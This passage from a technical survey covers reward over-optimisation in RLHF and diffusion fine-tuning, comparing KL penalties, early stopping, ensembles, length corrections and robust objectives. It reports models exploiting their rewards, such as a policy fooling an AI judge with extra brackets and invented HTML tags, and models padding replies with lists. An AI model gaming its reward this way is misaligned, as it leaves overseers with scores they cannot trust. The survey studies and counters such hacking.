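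Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found the mistake of differentiating the estimate in several open-source projects and papers. They also describe a mistake that affects replies of more than one token. An early token influences how far the later ones diverge, and code that handles each token separately omits this part of the gradient. The simplified gradient in DPOK omits it too. Fine-tuning a diffusion model otherwise needs no choice of estimator, because the program can compute each step's divergence exactly from the two predicted means.

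The results for k2 are promising but narrower. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compares all three estimates in the loss for diffusion language models. With k1, the estimated divergence fell below zero and the gradients exploded, and with k3 the gradients spiked. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses the value of k3 for monitoring and the gradient of k2 for training. When training reuses old samples, the k2 gradient is also biased, though generally less than the others.

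Some programs also clip the log ratio to between −τ and τ, so that a few extreme replies can't dominate the estimate. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that clipping reduces sampling noise but introduces an error that more samples can't remove. In the β = 1 example, setting τ = 1 reduces C's log ratio from 2.47 to 1 and the measured divergence from 0.30 to 0.12. Once a reply's log ratio exceeds τ, its penalty stays at β · τ each time it appears, even if the model makes the reply still more likely.

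### Whether a penalty does more than early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy of the same size, using several KL penalty strengths. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had diverged from its starting point. A stronger penalty made a run settle at a smaller divergence, but stopping an unpenalised run at that divergence would have given the same gold score.

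The penalty did raise the proxy score at any given divergence. This agrees with the derivation, since π* has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same divergence, and the formula does not include the true reward. PPO's clipping also slows the growth of the divergence, and it seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. Gao and colleagues could not explain why, and they warn that the whole result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

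If a KL penalty always had the same effect as early stopping, developers would do better without one. A single unpenalised run with saved checkpoints gives the whole curve, while each value of β needs its own run.

Later evidence suggests that the equivalence does not always hold. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained chat models against learned reward models and stopped every run early based on its win rate during training. Compared with no penalty, a KL penalty raised the win rate against the reference answers from 12.8% to 16.9% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 21.7% to 27.6% for the one with 1.5 billion, and from 44.2% to 52.8% for the one with 3 billion.

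The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because the researchers tried several strengths and kept the best, while the unpenalised runs had no strength to tune. But that advantage alone is unlikely to explain a gap of almost nine points on the largest model. The safest reading is that stopping gives most of the protection and a penalty sometimes leads training along a better path.

### Image generators with and without a penalty

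Fan and colleagues tested the KL penalty in DPOK on one prompt, "A green colored rabbit". The model trained with the penalty scored well on both ImageReward, which it was trained on, and a separate aesthetic score. Some pictures from the model trained without it had over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. When they added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, the aesthetic score improved but ImageReward generally fell.

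DDPO beat DPOK's scores without a penalty. Black and colleagues picked checkpoints by eye instead, citing the finding that a penalty may be equivalent to early stopping. The two results are compatible, because a penalty can protect a model that trains for a fixed time, while a person looking at the pictures can protect it by stopping in time. But results from one prompt are weak evidence for the penalty, and a choice made by eye is hard for another team to repeat.

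In a larger comparison, He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO on two rewards, legible text and GenEval's checks. They did not use HPSv3, a predictor of human preference, in training. The variety score measures how much pictures for the same prompt differ.

| Method | Text reward | HPSv3 | Variety | GenEval reward | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
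| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The runs in the second and third rows omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so they differ only in the penalty. Omitting the division helped a little. The unpenalised models trained with the division scored 8.11 and 6.73 on HPSv3.

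The ordinary penalty kept the pictures at least as good as the original model's, but it slowed learning. After 2,000 steps, the penalised model reached 0.81 on GenEval, while the unpenalised model reached 0.94. The unpenalised run's HPSv3 score when its GenEval score passed 0.81 would show whether stopping early preserves image quality as well as the penalty does, but that score is missing.

The penalty reduced accuracy most clearly in a counting task, where He et al. trained models to draw one to nine objects. After 2,000 steps, accuracy was 0.41 with a penalty weight of β = 0.04, 0.56 with β = 0.01 and 0.77 with no penalty. On ten objects, which no model had trained on, accuracy was 0.09, 0.27 and 0.28, respectively.

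### Penalising only the doubtful pictures

GARDO, the method in the last row of the table, applies a fairly strong penalty to a small share of the pictures. It uses two inexpensive scorers, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, to find pictures that the proxy may be overrating:

doubt = share of the batch the picture beats on the proxy − average share it beats on the two other scorers

A picture that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy, but only 30% and 40% on the other two scorers, has a doubt score of 0.60. The program penalises roughly the 10% of pictures with the highest doubt scores and leaves the rest unpenalised. It also replaces the reference model with the current model whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps. To reward variety, it multiplies the advantage of each above-average picture by its distance from the most similar picture in the group.

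GARDO matched the GenEval score of training without any penalty and did much less damage. However, HPSv3 fell to 9.27, below 9.70 for the original model and 10.17 with the ordinary penalty, so GARDO reduced the trade-off without removing it. Its lead in variety is partly to be expected, because the bonus and the test compare pictures using the same image network. Without the bonus, variety was 20.0 and HPSv3 was 8.61.

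The method depends on the extra scorers detecting what the proxy misses. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the aesthetic rating did worse than chance at this, so it might not flag a bent tennis racket. According to He and colleagues, it's also unclear whether the method will scale to video, where extra scorers take far more computing.

### Repairing the clip

PPO and GRPO clip probability ratios to limit each update, but *GRPO-Guard* shows that the upper limit did not work in Flow-GRPO. None of the measured ratios exceeded it, and ratios fell below the lower limit only at the final denoising step. Clipping therefore did not stop training from reinforcing high-scoring images too strongly.

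The formula for a Gaussian step suggests why. If the old and new versions of a step have a KL divergence of k nats, the logarithm of the ratio has a mean of −k and a variance of 2k over samples from the old version. The ratio exceeds 1 only 16% of the time at 2 nats, and only 2% at 8 nats. As the model moves, the ratios tend to fall away from the upper limit that should restrain the well-rewarded samples.

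GRPO-Guard corrects this bias, so the clip acts about equally often at both limits and across all the steps. In 100 side-by-side comparisons for each of two tasks, people clearly preferred the quality of its pictures to the baseline's. Adding a KL penalty of 0.04 to Flow-GRPO slowed its learning substantially. GRPO-Guard learned faster than this penalised version and reached a higher gold score, which combines separate quality measures. It kept this advantage when it used the same penalty. It is useful to log clipping at each limit separately, since a single clip fraction would have hidden the bias.

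### Checkable rewards and judges that models can fool

Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the recipes for checkable rewards that omit the KL penalty, and note that the Kimi team kept one to keep training stable. Their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show when omitting the penalty is reasonable. They trained models with two kinds of reward, one from a program that checks the answer and one from a small language model that judges it against the correct answer. The table gives the models' true accuracy on new problems.

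| Method | Checked answer, 0.5B model | Checked answer, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the reward came from checked answers, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one. When the reward came from the judge, the penalty prevented the larger model from collapsing. In the runs without a penalty, the model had learned to raise its score from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The value of a penalty therefore depends on how easily the model can exploit the reward, which is why advice from mathematics training doesn't carry over to chat or pictures.

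Training can reduce accuracy on some problems even when the reward comes from checking the answers. On a harder set of problems, an unpenalised model improved at every level of difficulty for 250 steps. By step 1,000, its accuracy had fallen from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest fifth and risen from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest fifth.

### Staying away from sharp peaks

Gradient regularisation, the last row of the table, puts no limit on the distance from the reference model. It starts from the idea that exploits tend to be sharp peaks of the proxy, where a slight change in a reply, such as one odd tag, changes the score a lot. Training near a sharp peak produces large gradients, so the method subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient length from the objective:

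objective = average proxy reward − γ · ‖∇J‖²

To apply this, the program computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same replies. The difference between the two gradients indicates how to move the parameters towards a flatter region. In one experiment, this raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the replies took 7.4 seconds.

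The method also did best in the chat experiments, with win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% for the three model sizes. It helped most when the reward model was weak. The gradient norm was also a useful warning sign, since it rose just as an unpenalised model began to exploit errors in its judge's scoring.

The theory behind the method assumes continuous actions drawn from a Gaussian, but text generation doesn't meet this assumption. Ackermann and colleagues also admit that the method could favour an exploit that forms a broad plateau instead of a peak. A preference for longer answers may be one, because each added sentence raises the score a little. They did not see this failure in their experiments, but the possibility means that a small gradient doesn't rule out reward exploitation.

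They also studied reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model with the current one, as GARDO does. In theory, resets only weaken the penalty. Each round multiplies the current reference probabilities by e^(r/β), so *i* rounds give the same best policy as one round at β/*i*. In the example with replies A, B and C, one, two and four rounds at β = 2 correspond to the rows for β = 2, 1 and 0.5, and the true reward falls from 0.33 to 0.24 to −0.84.

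In practice the resets did more than that. On Reddit summaries, with a larger model as gold judge, they raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β did as well. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to long training between resets, which lets the model reach flatter regions where the reward model is more accurate. But on the chat task, resets did no better than an ordinary penalty at 1.5 billion parameters and did worse at 3 billion. A developer who uses resets should still measure drift from the original model, because the divergence from the latest reference model returns to zero at every reset.

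### Chi-squared penalties

A χ² penalty changes how steeply probability grows with the proxy reward. If the penalty is β · χ², the best policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · ( 1 + (r(y) − average r) / 2β )

as long as no factor is negative, where the average is over the reference model's replies. Probability now grows in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially. In the three-reply example, β = 0.165 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.909 and 0.091. The proxy reward is 1.18 and the true reward is 0.73. A KL penalty tuned to the same proxy reward gives a true reward of about 0.01, because it makes C much more common.

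The example favours the χ² penalty because the overrated reply is rare and its score is far above the others. With a smaller β, probability moves from B to C here as well. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model test, both penalties prevented a decline, and χ² was only slightly better.

There is also a theoretical argument for χ². Tang and colleagues, in their analysis of clipping, bound the average error of the proxy on the trained model's outputs by

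√(1 + χ²) · (root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution)

If that error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.2 at χ² = 3. At χ² = 99 the bound is 1.0, which is the full range of the scale and so rules out nothing. Noise makes χ² hard to estimate in practice, because a few replies that have become much more likely can outweigh the rest of the batch.

### The errors that remain

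None of these limits changes the proxy reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that keeping a model near its reference suppresses useful improvements and avoids the question of what the model should optimise. The three-reply example supports their objection. The best KL penalty achieves a true reward of only 0.33. Correcting the proxy's score for C to −2 would raise the true reward from training with β = 0.5 from −0.84 to 0.76.

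Their alternative treats the proxy as uncertain. It considers every set of rewards within some distance of the proxy's and minimises the worst-case regret, which is the gap in reward between the chosen policy and the best policy for those rewards. In practice, this adds a bonus to the reward in GRPO. In their test, the gold reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more cautious version, which maximised the worst-case reward instead of minimising regret, reached 0.79.

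Even this method uses KL divergence to decide how far to distrust the proxy. Wang and colleagues justify this with a bound that holds for any positive λ:

average error ≤ ( KL + ln(average of e^(λ · error) under the reference model) ) / λ

For the β = 1 policy in the example, the tightest version of the bound is 0.78 and the actual average error is 0.59. The bound has little use when the error is heavy-tailed, because the exponential average becomes very large or infinite. When the error has light tails, limiting drift limits the harm, but it doesn't improve the replies that the reward overrates.

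### Choosing β and a stopping point

No published value of β transfers safely between projects, because its effect depends on the scale of the reward and on how the code computes the penalty. The evidence supports the following procedure:

1. **Fix the scale and check the code.** Rescale the reward so that the reference model's outputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For text, put k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss with a gradient that covers the whole reply. Confirm that raising β lowers the divergence.
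2. **Preview the effect without training.** Draw many outputs per prompt from the reference model and weight each one by e^(r/β), for several values of β. Have careful judges rate the outputs that gain most weight. This can expose a bad proxy within an afternoon, but it misses rare exploits. With 100 samples per prompt, a reply like C fails to appear 37% of the time.
3. **Run short trials.** For answers that a program checks, start without a penalty. For a learned reward or an AI judge, also try three or four values of β, each about three times the last. Save checkpoints at regular intervals of divergence, not just of time.
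4. **Plot independent quality against divergence.** Use human comparisons where possible, and a scorer that played no part in training, or in selecting samples, for the checkpoints in between. If the curves for different values of β coincide, the penalty is only acting as a brake, and stopping early will do the same job with fewer runs. If a penalised run is better at the same divergence, keep the penalty.
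5. **Stop before the peak is obvious.** With 400 comparisons per checkpoint, each win rate has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a small drop between two checkpoints proves little. When several checkpoints are too close to separate, take the one with the smallest divergence.
6. **Test the chosen checkpoint again.** Use new prompts and new judgements. If 20 checkpoints were equally good, the luckiest would still appear almost five points better than the average, so the score that selected a checkpoint will usually flatter it.
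7. **Set alarms for the full run.** Pause if the divergence passes the value at the chosen checkpoint, if the gradient length climbs while the reward is rising, or if one side of the clip never acts. Then read the outputs before deciding whether to continue.

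## Making the reward harder to exploit

A KL penalty makes overrated outputs rarer but leaves their scores too high. Other remedies are meant to correct the scores by collecting new labels, combining several reward models, or changing how a score becomes a reward.

### Fresh labels

Training moves the generator away from the outputs that the reward model learned from. The most direct fix is to collect human judgements of the new outputs and retrain the reward model on them.

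Ziegler and colleagues did this while PPO was running. They retrained the reward model 19 times, each time from a fresh start on all the labels so far. After a fraction f of the training, the number of labels was

labels = initial + (total − initial) · (1 − (1 − f)²)

so three-quarters of the new labels arrived in the first half of training. Some of the comparisons showed labellers two replies from the original model beside two from the current one. Such mixed comparisons matter once a bad habit has spread to every reply, because comparing two replies that share the habit reveals nothing about it.

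They compared the online version with a model whose 60,000 labels all came from the original model's replies. For Reddit summaries, the paper's introduction reports that labellers preferred the online version 71% of the time, but its table of results gives 64%. For news articles, the figure is 65%. On the two style tasks, the online version won only 50% and 52% of comparisons, probably because the models needed few labels to learn a style. Part of the lead on summaries may be due to differences between training runs, which were expensive to repeat with human labels.

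The online summariser was also the one that copied whole sentences. New labels can't correct a habit that the labellers reward, and here online collection made the habit harder to notice. By the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's labels. A bug in any one of labelling, reward modelling or PPO stopped all three. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended working in batches: train the policy against a frozen reward model, collect labels on the new replies, retrain the reward model, and repeat.

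*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of labellers. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled pairs of replies, and PPO optimised a small language model against a newly trained proxy. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four.

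Training each proxy on all the labels collected so far worked best, partly because it provided more data. But a proxy trained only on the latest batch, which was no larger than the first, also did much better than the first-round proxy, so fresh outputs help even without more data. Restarting the policy from the reference model in every round was safest. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth.

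These results suggest planning for three or four batches rather than 19 retrainings. But they come from a gold model with consistent labels, so they can't show what happens when retraining reinforces people's mistakes. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may end up with shared blind spots instead of removing them.

### Combining several reward models

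If reward models make different mistakes, their disagreement can reveal an output that one of them scores too highly. For example, five models might give a sound reply scores of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 1.0 and 0.6, and a doubtful reply scores of 3.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8.

| Reward | Sound reply | Doubtful reply |
|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 0.80 | 3.00 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.50 |
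| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mean − 0.5 · variance | 0.79 | 0.49 |

Averaging shrinks the error but still ranks the doubtful reply first, whereas the median, the minimum and the variance penalty all rank the sound reply above it.

Coste and colleagues tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using the 7-billion-parameter gold model that Wolf and colleagues later used. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. In one version, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

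With best-of-n, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single proxy with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's minimum score or a variance penalty avoided over-optimisation up to 12,500 samples, while using the mean led to over-optimisation with noisy labels. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation, but needed a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 to prevent it. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance a lot.

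In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. The resulting 25 reward models per size had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But two reward models with different pretraining picked different replies as the best of 16 more than half the time.

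Reward-model ensembles worked better when their members differed in pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. On Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the best-of-n choice higher than the starting model's summary 90% of the time when the ensemble's five members had different pretraining, 87.3% when they shared it, and 85.3% for an average single model.

The experiment also exposed a problem with taking the minimum score across an ensemble. The absolute level of a learned reward is arbitrary, so a member whose scores all happen to be 5 points higher than the others' will almost never supply the minimum, however well it ranks responses. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small multiple of (r(preferred) + r(rejected))² to the loss, which keeps the scores for each pair centred on zero.

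The ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. Suppose all five models score a padded list between 1.8 and 2.2, with a variance of 0.02. The mean is 2.0, the minimum is 1.8 and the penalised score is 1.99, so the list scores higher than the sound reply under every rule. Something very similar happened in training. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected chat replies in the human data contained lists, but after PPO against the ensemble, about 50% of replies did. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries instead became short and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid errors.

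Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline examples but agree too much about examples far from their training data, which are the kind that PPO trains the policy to produce. Their results probably differ from those of Coste and colleagues partly because of the choice of judge, since a gold model can't be used to detect errors that the proxies learned from its own labels.

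Wang and colleagues later got worse results with ensembles in a benchmark of their distributionally robust method. The gold reward peaked at 0.94 with the mean of an ensemble and 1.00 with a variance penalty, compared with 1.20 for ordinary PPO. They were comparing ensembles with their own method, on a model with half a billion parameters, so they may not have found the best settings for ensembles, but the result shows that an ensemble can lower the peak gold reward.

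Ensembles also take more memory and computing time, since every member has to score every output. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tries to avoid this by estimating the uncertainty of a single reward model. Another approach is to average the parameters of several reward models into one network that takes no more computing time than a single model.

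Averaging weights makes sense only if each parameter plays a similar role in every network, so researchers combine models fine-tuned from the same pretrained one. This gives up the diversity in pretraining that Eisenstein and colleagues found most helpful. Ramé and colleagues, who introduced weight-averaged reward models in 2024, reported that these models beat ensembles. Wolf and colleagues found little difference between weight averaging and ensembling when they combined proxies from successive rounds, and neither clearly beat the latest proxy alone. Pooling the labels worked better than both, although with larger proxies, ensembles came close to the pooled result by the fourth round.

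### Taking length out of the score

When the bias is known, the designer can subtract it. One way is to estimate how much the score rises with length on a set of existing replies and remove that part. If an extra 100 tokens add 0.5 points on average, the corrected reward is

corrected reward = score − 0.5 · (tokens / 100)

The corrected reward no longer depends linearly on length for those replies. But the trained model will write different replies, for which the estimate may be wrong, and it may learn to exploit another feature that the reward model scores too highly.

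Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated the second problem. They trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model with GRPO and subtracted λ points from the reward per 100 tokens, with λ = 0, 4 or 8. At λ = 4, cutting a reply from 250 tokens to 100 reduces the penalty by 6 points. The penalty shortened replies, but the model expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. With λ = 0, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. A likely reason is that caveats and explanations make replies longer.

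These were blunt penalties, and a correction fitted to the data might do less harm. A more general proof shows that no score computed on a fixed set of replies can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every reply in the set. Two corrected rewards can give the same scores to all those replies but different scores to replies that only the trained model will write. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported the evidence needed to show that the bias had gone.

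### Bounding and capping

A bounded reward limits the effect of extreme scores. For example, the designer can subtract a typical reply's score from each reply's score and pass the difference z through the S-shaped function σ that the reward-model loss uses, so that the reward levels off at 1.

Suppose an ordinary reply has a raw reward of z = 0, a good one has z = 2 and an exploit has z = 8. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the good reply relative to the ordinary one by e², or 7.4, and those of the exploit by e⁸, or 2,981. Bounding the rewards with a sigmoid changes them to 0.500, 0.881 and 0.9997. If β is then set to 0.19, the best policy still multiplies the odds of the good reply by 7.4, but it multiplies those of the exploit by only 14.

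Bounding the reward with an increasing function doesn't change the order of replies, so the exploit still scores highest and best-of-n picks the same reply as before. Bounding therefore works only alongside another restraint on the policy, such as a KL penalty or early stopping. GRPO can also undo the effect of bounding, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies tiny differences between replies that all score close to 1.

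Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) apply a similar idea to rewards with several components. They look for the level at which each component stops tracking quality, and constrain training so that no component exceeds its level. Suppose a reward is the sum of a detail score and a politeness score, and independent ratings stop rising once politeness reaches 0.7. Reply A scores 0.6 for detail and 0.7 for politeness, and reply B scores 0.4 and 1.0. B has the higher sum, 1.4 to 1.3. With politeness capped at 0.7, A has the higher sum, 1.3 to 1.1.

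Capping individual components of the reward, unlike bounding the total, can reverse how two replies rank. But finding the caps requires independent measurements of quality, and a cap found while training on one component may be wrong when the others change too.

### Allowing for error in the reward

Wang and colleagues' distributionally robust method minimises worst-case regret, while the more cautious alternative maximises worst-case reward. For example, suppose three replies have proxy scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, and the errors in these scores add up to at most 0.5.

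| Aim | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest proxy reward | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.30 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Highest worst-case reward | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.35 |

If the second reply is really worth 1.3, a policy that always gives the first loses 0.30 compared with the best choice. Giving the first reply 70% of the time and the second 30% reduces the largest possible loss to 0.21. Maximising the worst-case reward gives both replies the same probability, even though the proxy scores the first higher.

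For a real language model, Wang and colleagues approximate the regret solution by giving a bonus to sampled replies that score well but that the policy rarely writes. They prove that minimising regret does at least as well as maximising the worst-case reward if the proxy ranks all replies correctly. This helps explain why the more cautious method did so badly in their experiment. The proof does not explain resistance to exploits, because it assumes a correct ranking and an exploit is by definition a reply that the proxy ranks too high.

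The gold model, which served as the held-out evaluator, was not fully independent of the training setup. It did not supply rewards during training, but Wang and colleagues used it to set the initial allowance for error and to tune other settings. It also belongs to the same DeBERTa-v3 family as the proxy. The method's lead over GRPO therefore needs to be confirmed with a judge that was not used for tuning.

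### Smoothing an image reward

An image classifier can mislabel a picture after changes to its pixels that nobody would notice. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking as the same kind of adversarial attack. Like gradient regularisation for language models, their method rests on the idea that a reward model is least reliable where its score is steep. It replaces the score with the lowest score among nearby pictures:

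flattened score = lowest r(x + δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ ≈ r(x) − ρ · ‖∇r(x)‖

If ρ = 0.01, a picture with a score of 0.30 and a gradient of length 1 has a flattened score of 0.29, while a picture with a score of 0.33 and a gradient of length 10 drops to 0.23. The program finds the nearby picture by taking a single step against the gradient. It also shifts the generator's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the score, then computes the training gradient with both changes applied. The reward model does not need to be retrained.

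Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS and evaluated it with two other predictors of human preference. The results below use prompts from the HPS test set:

| Training | HPS-v2.1 (×100) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL, flattened | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

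All three scores rose in both comparisons, so the method does more than slow training down. But the largest gain was over an AlignProp run that had barely improved the reward it was trained on, which suggests that flattening made up for weak optimisation. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, PickScore barely changed, from 22.40 before training to 22.37 after ReFL and 22.41 with flattening.

The evidence for the underlying theory is suggestive. During training, the steepness of the reward correlated with PickScore at −0.80 and with ImageReward at −0.67, but two quantities that both drift over a run can correlate without one causing the other. The method also needs a differentiable reward, which rules out rewards based on file size or pass-or-fail checks. Kim and Sim leave versions for PPO to future work.

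### Comparing pictures and scoring whole sets

Pointwise image rewards work badly with GRPO. If four pictures score 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.60, their advantages are −0.66, −0.58, −0.50 and 1.73. The last picture may be an exploit, yet training pushes the model toward it and away from the other three, however good they are. Pref-GRPO has a preference model compare the pictures in pairs and uses each picture's win rate as its reward. If the order stays the same, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training then pushes the model less strongly toward the last picture, and also pushes it toward the third.

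A win rate still depends on the preference model choosing the right picture. He and colleagues also object that comparing every pair takes too much computation, since a group of 24 pictures has 276 pairs, and that the method works only with preference rewards. Omitting GRPO's division by the standard deviation takes no extra computation and helped a little in their own tests.

Adding rewards for different qualities is another common remedy. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trains on several rewards at once and predicts each separately during denoising. Training on GenEval alone had produced simplified pictures with missing backgrounds. A KL penalty delayed this but did not prevent it. Runs with and without the penalty looked similarly bad once they reached the same reward. More rewards help only if at least one of them detects the flaw. Hong and colleagues combined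 a preference score with a detector and still got distorted objects until they added a reward aimed at artefacts.

Neither pairwise comparisons nor extra scores for single pictures can detect that a generator keeps drawing the same thing. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, therefore reward whole sets of pictures using FID, the statistical distance between generated and real images. Computing FID usually takes 50,000 pictures and gives one number for all of them, which is too little information to train on. Their solution works as follows:

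1. Generate 5,000 pictures, with equal numbers from each class.
2. Replace 50 of them with new pictures from the same classes.
3. Compute the FID of the altered set, and give its negative as the reward to all 50 new pictures.
4. Repeat with other groups of 50, and train on the best quarter. Regenerate the 5,000 pictures every 10 training steps.

This protects variety. For example, suppose half the dogs in real pictures face left, but 3,000 of 5,000 generated dogs do. Replacing 50 typical generated pictures with right-facing dogs lowers the share facing left to 59.4%, while replacing them with left-facing dogs raises it to 60.4%. The right-facing dogs get the higher reward, although a score for single pictures might rate both groups equally. The incentive to generate more right-facing dogs disappears once the share facing left reaches one half.

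On the image generator SiT, the method lowered FID from 8.30 to 5.77. Training the same model on ImageReward until the reward stopped rising increased FID to 34.26 and filled the pictures with rainbow patterns. Part of this gap is expected, because only the first model was trained on FID. The method also lowered a second distance, which uses features from a different image network, DINOv2, from 230 to 165. This suggests that the model did not merely exploit the network used to compute FID, although both distances compare the same simple statistics of the features.

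The method has narrower uses than a preference score because it needs a collection of real images that already show what the designer wants. Li and colleagues tested it on fixed ImageNet classes, not text prompts. Most of the gain disappeared when they generated images with a deterministic sampler instead of the random one used in training. To get around this, they used the FID reward to choose how to average eight checkpoints of another model, which let them use a deterministic sampler throughout, but FID improved only from 3.74 to 3.52.

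### What each test held out

These tests differ a great deal in how well they guard against a judge that shares the reward's blind spots.

| Remedy and test | Source of the training reward | Judge | Connection between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online labels, Ziegler and colleagues | Hired labellers | Hired labellers | Same labelling company and instructions |
| Repeated rounds, Wolf and colleagues | Proxies trained on gold labels | Gold model | The judge wrote the labels |
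| Ensembles, Coste and colleagues | Proxies trained on gold labels | Gold model | The judge wrote the labels |
| Ensembles, Eisenstein and colleagues | Reward models trained on human preferences | A larger reward model, and a prompted language model | The larger reward model trained on the same preferences |
| Length penalty, Lamparth and colleagues | A reward model minus a length penalty | Factual questions with known answers | None apparent |
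| Robust regret, Wang and colleagues | A small reward model | A larger reward model | Same model family, and the judge guided the tuning |
| Flattened reward, Kim and Sim | HPS | PickScore, ImageReward and 17 people | PickScore and HPS use related image encoders |
| Rewards for sets, Li and colleagues | FID | FID and a DINOv2 distance | FID is also the reward |

In tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, the amount of hacking detected after PPO depended on the judge. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensembles detected less than a language model that had never seen those preferences. Human judges are not necessarily independent either, as the copied summaries showed. Kim and Sim describe their panel of 17 as too small for firm conclusions.

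The length penalty was tested with the most independent judge, which revealed a harm that checking reply length alone would have missed. Other remedies might show similar harms if researchers measured qualities they had not set out to change. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising against a corrected reward from at least two different reference models, then reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery together with correctness. For images, researchers could similarly check variety, distorted objects and fidelity to the prompt after correcting any one of them, and have people compare the pictures.
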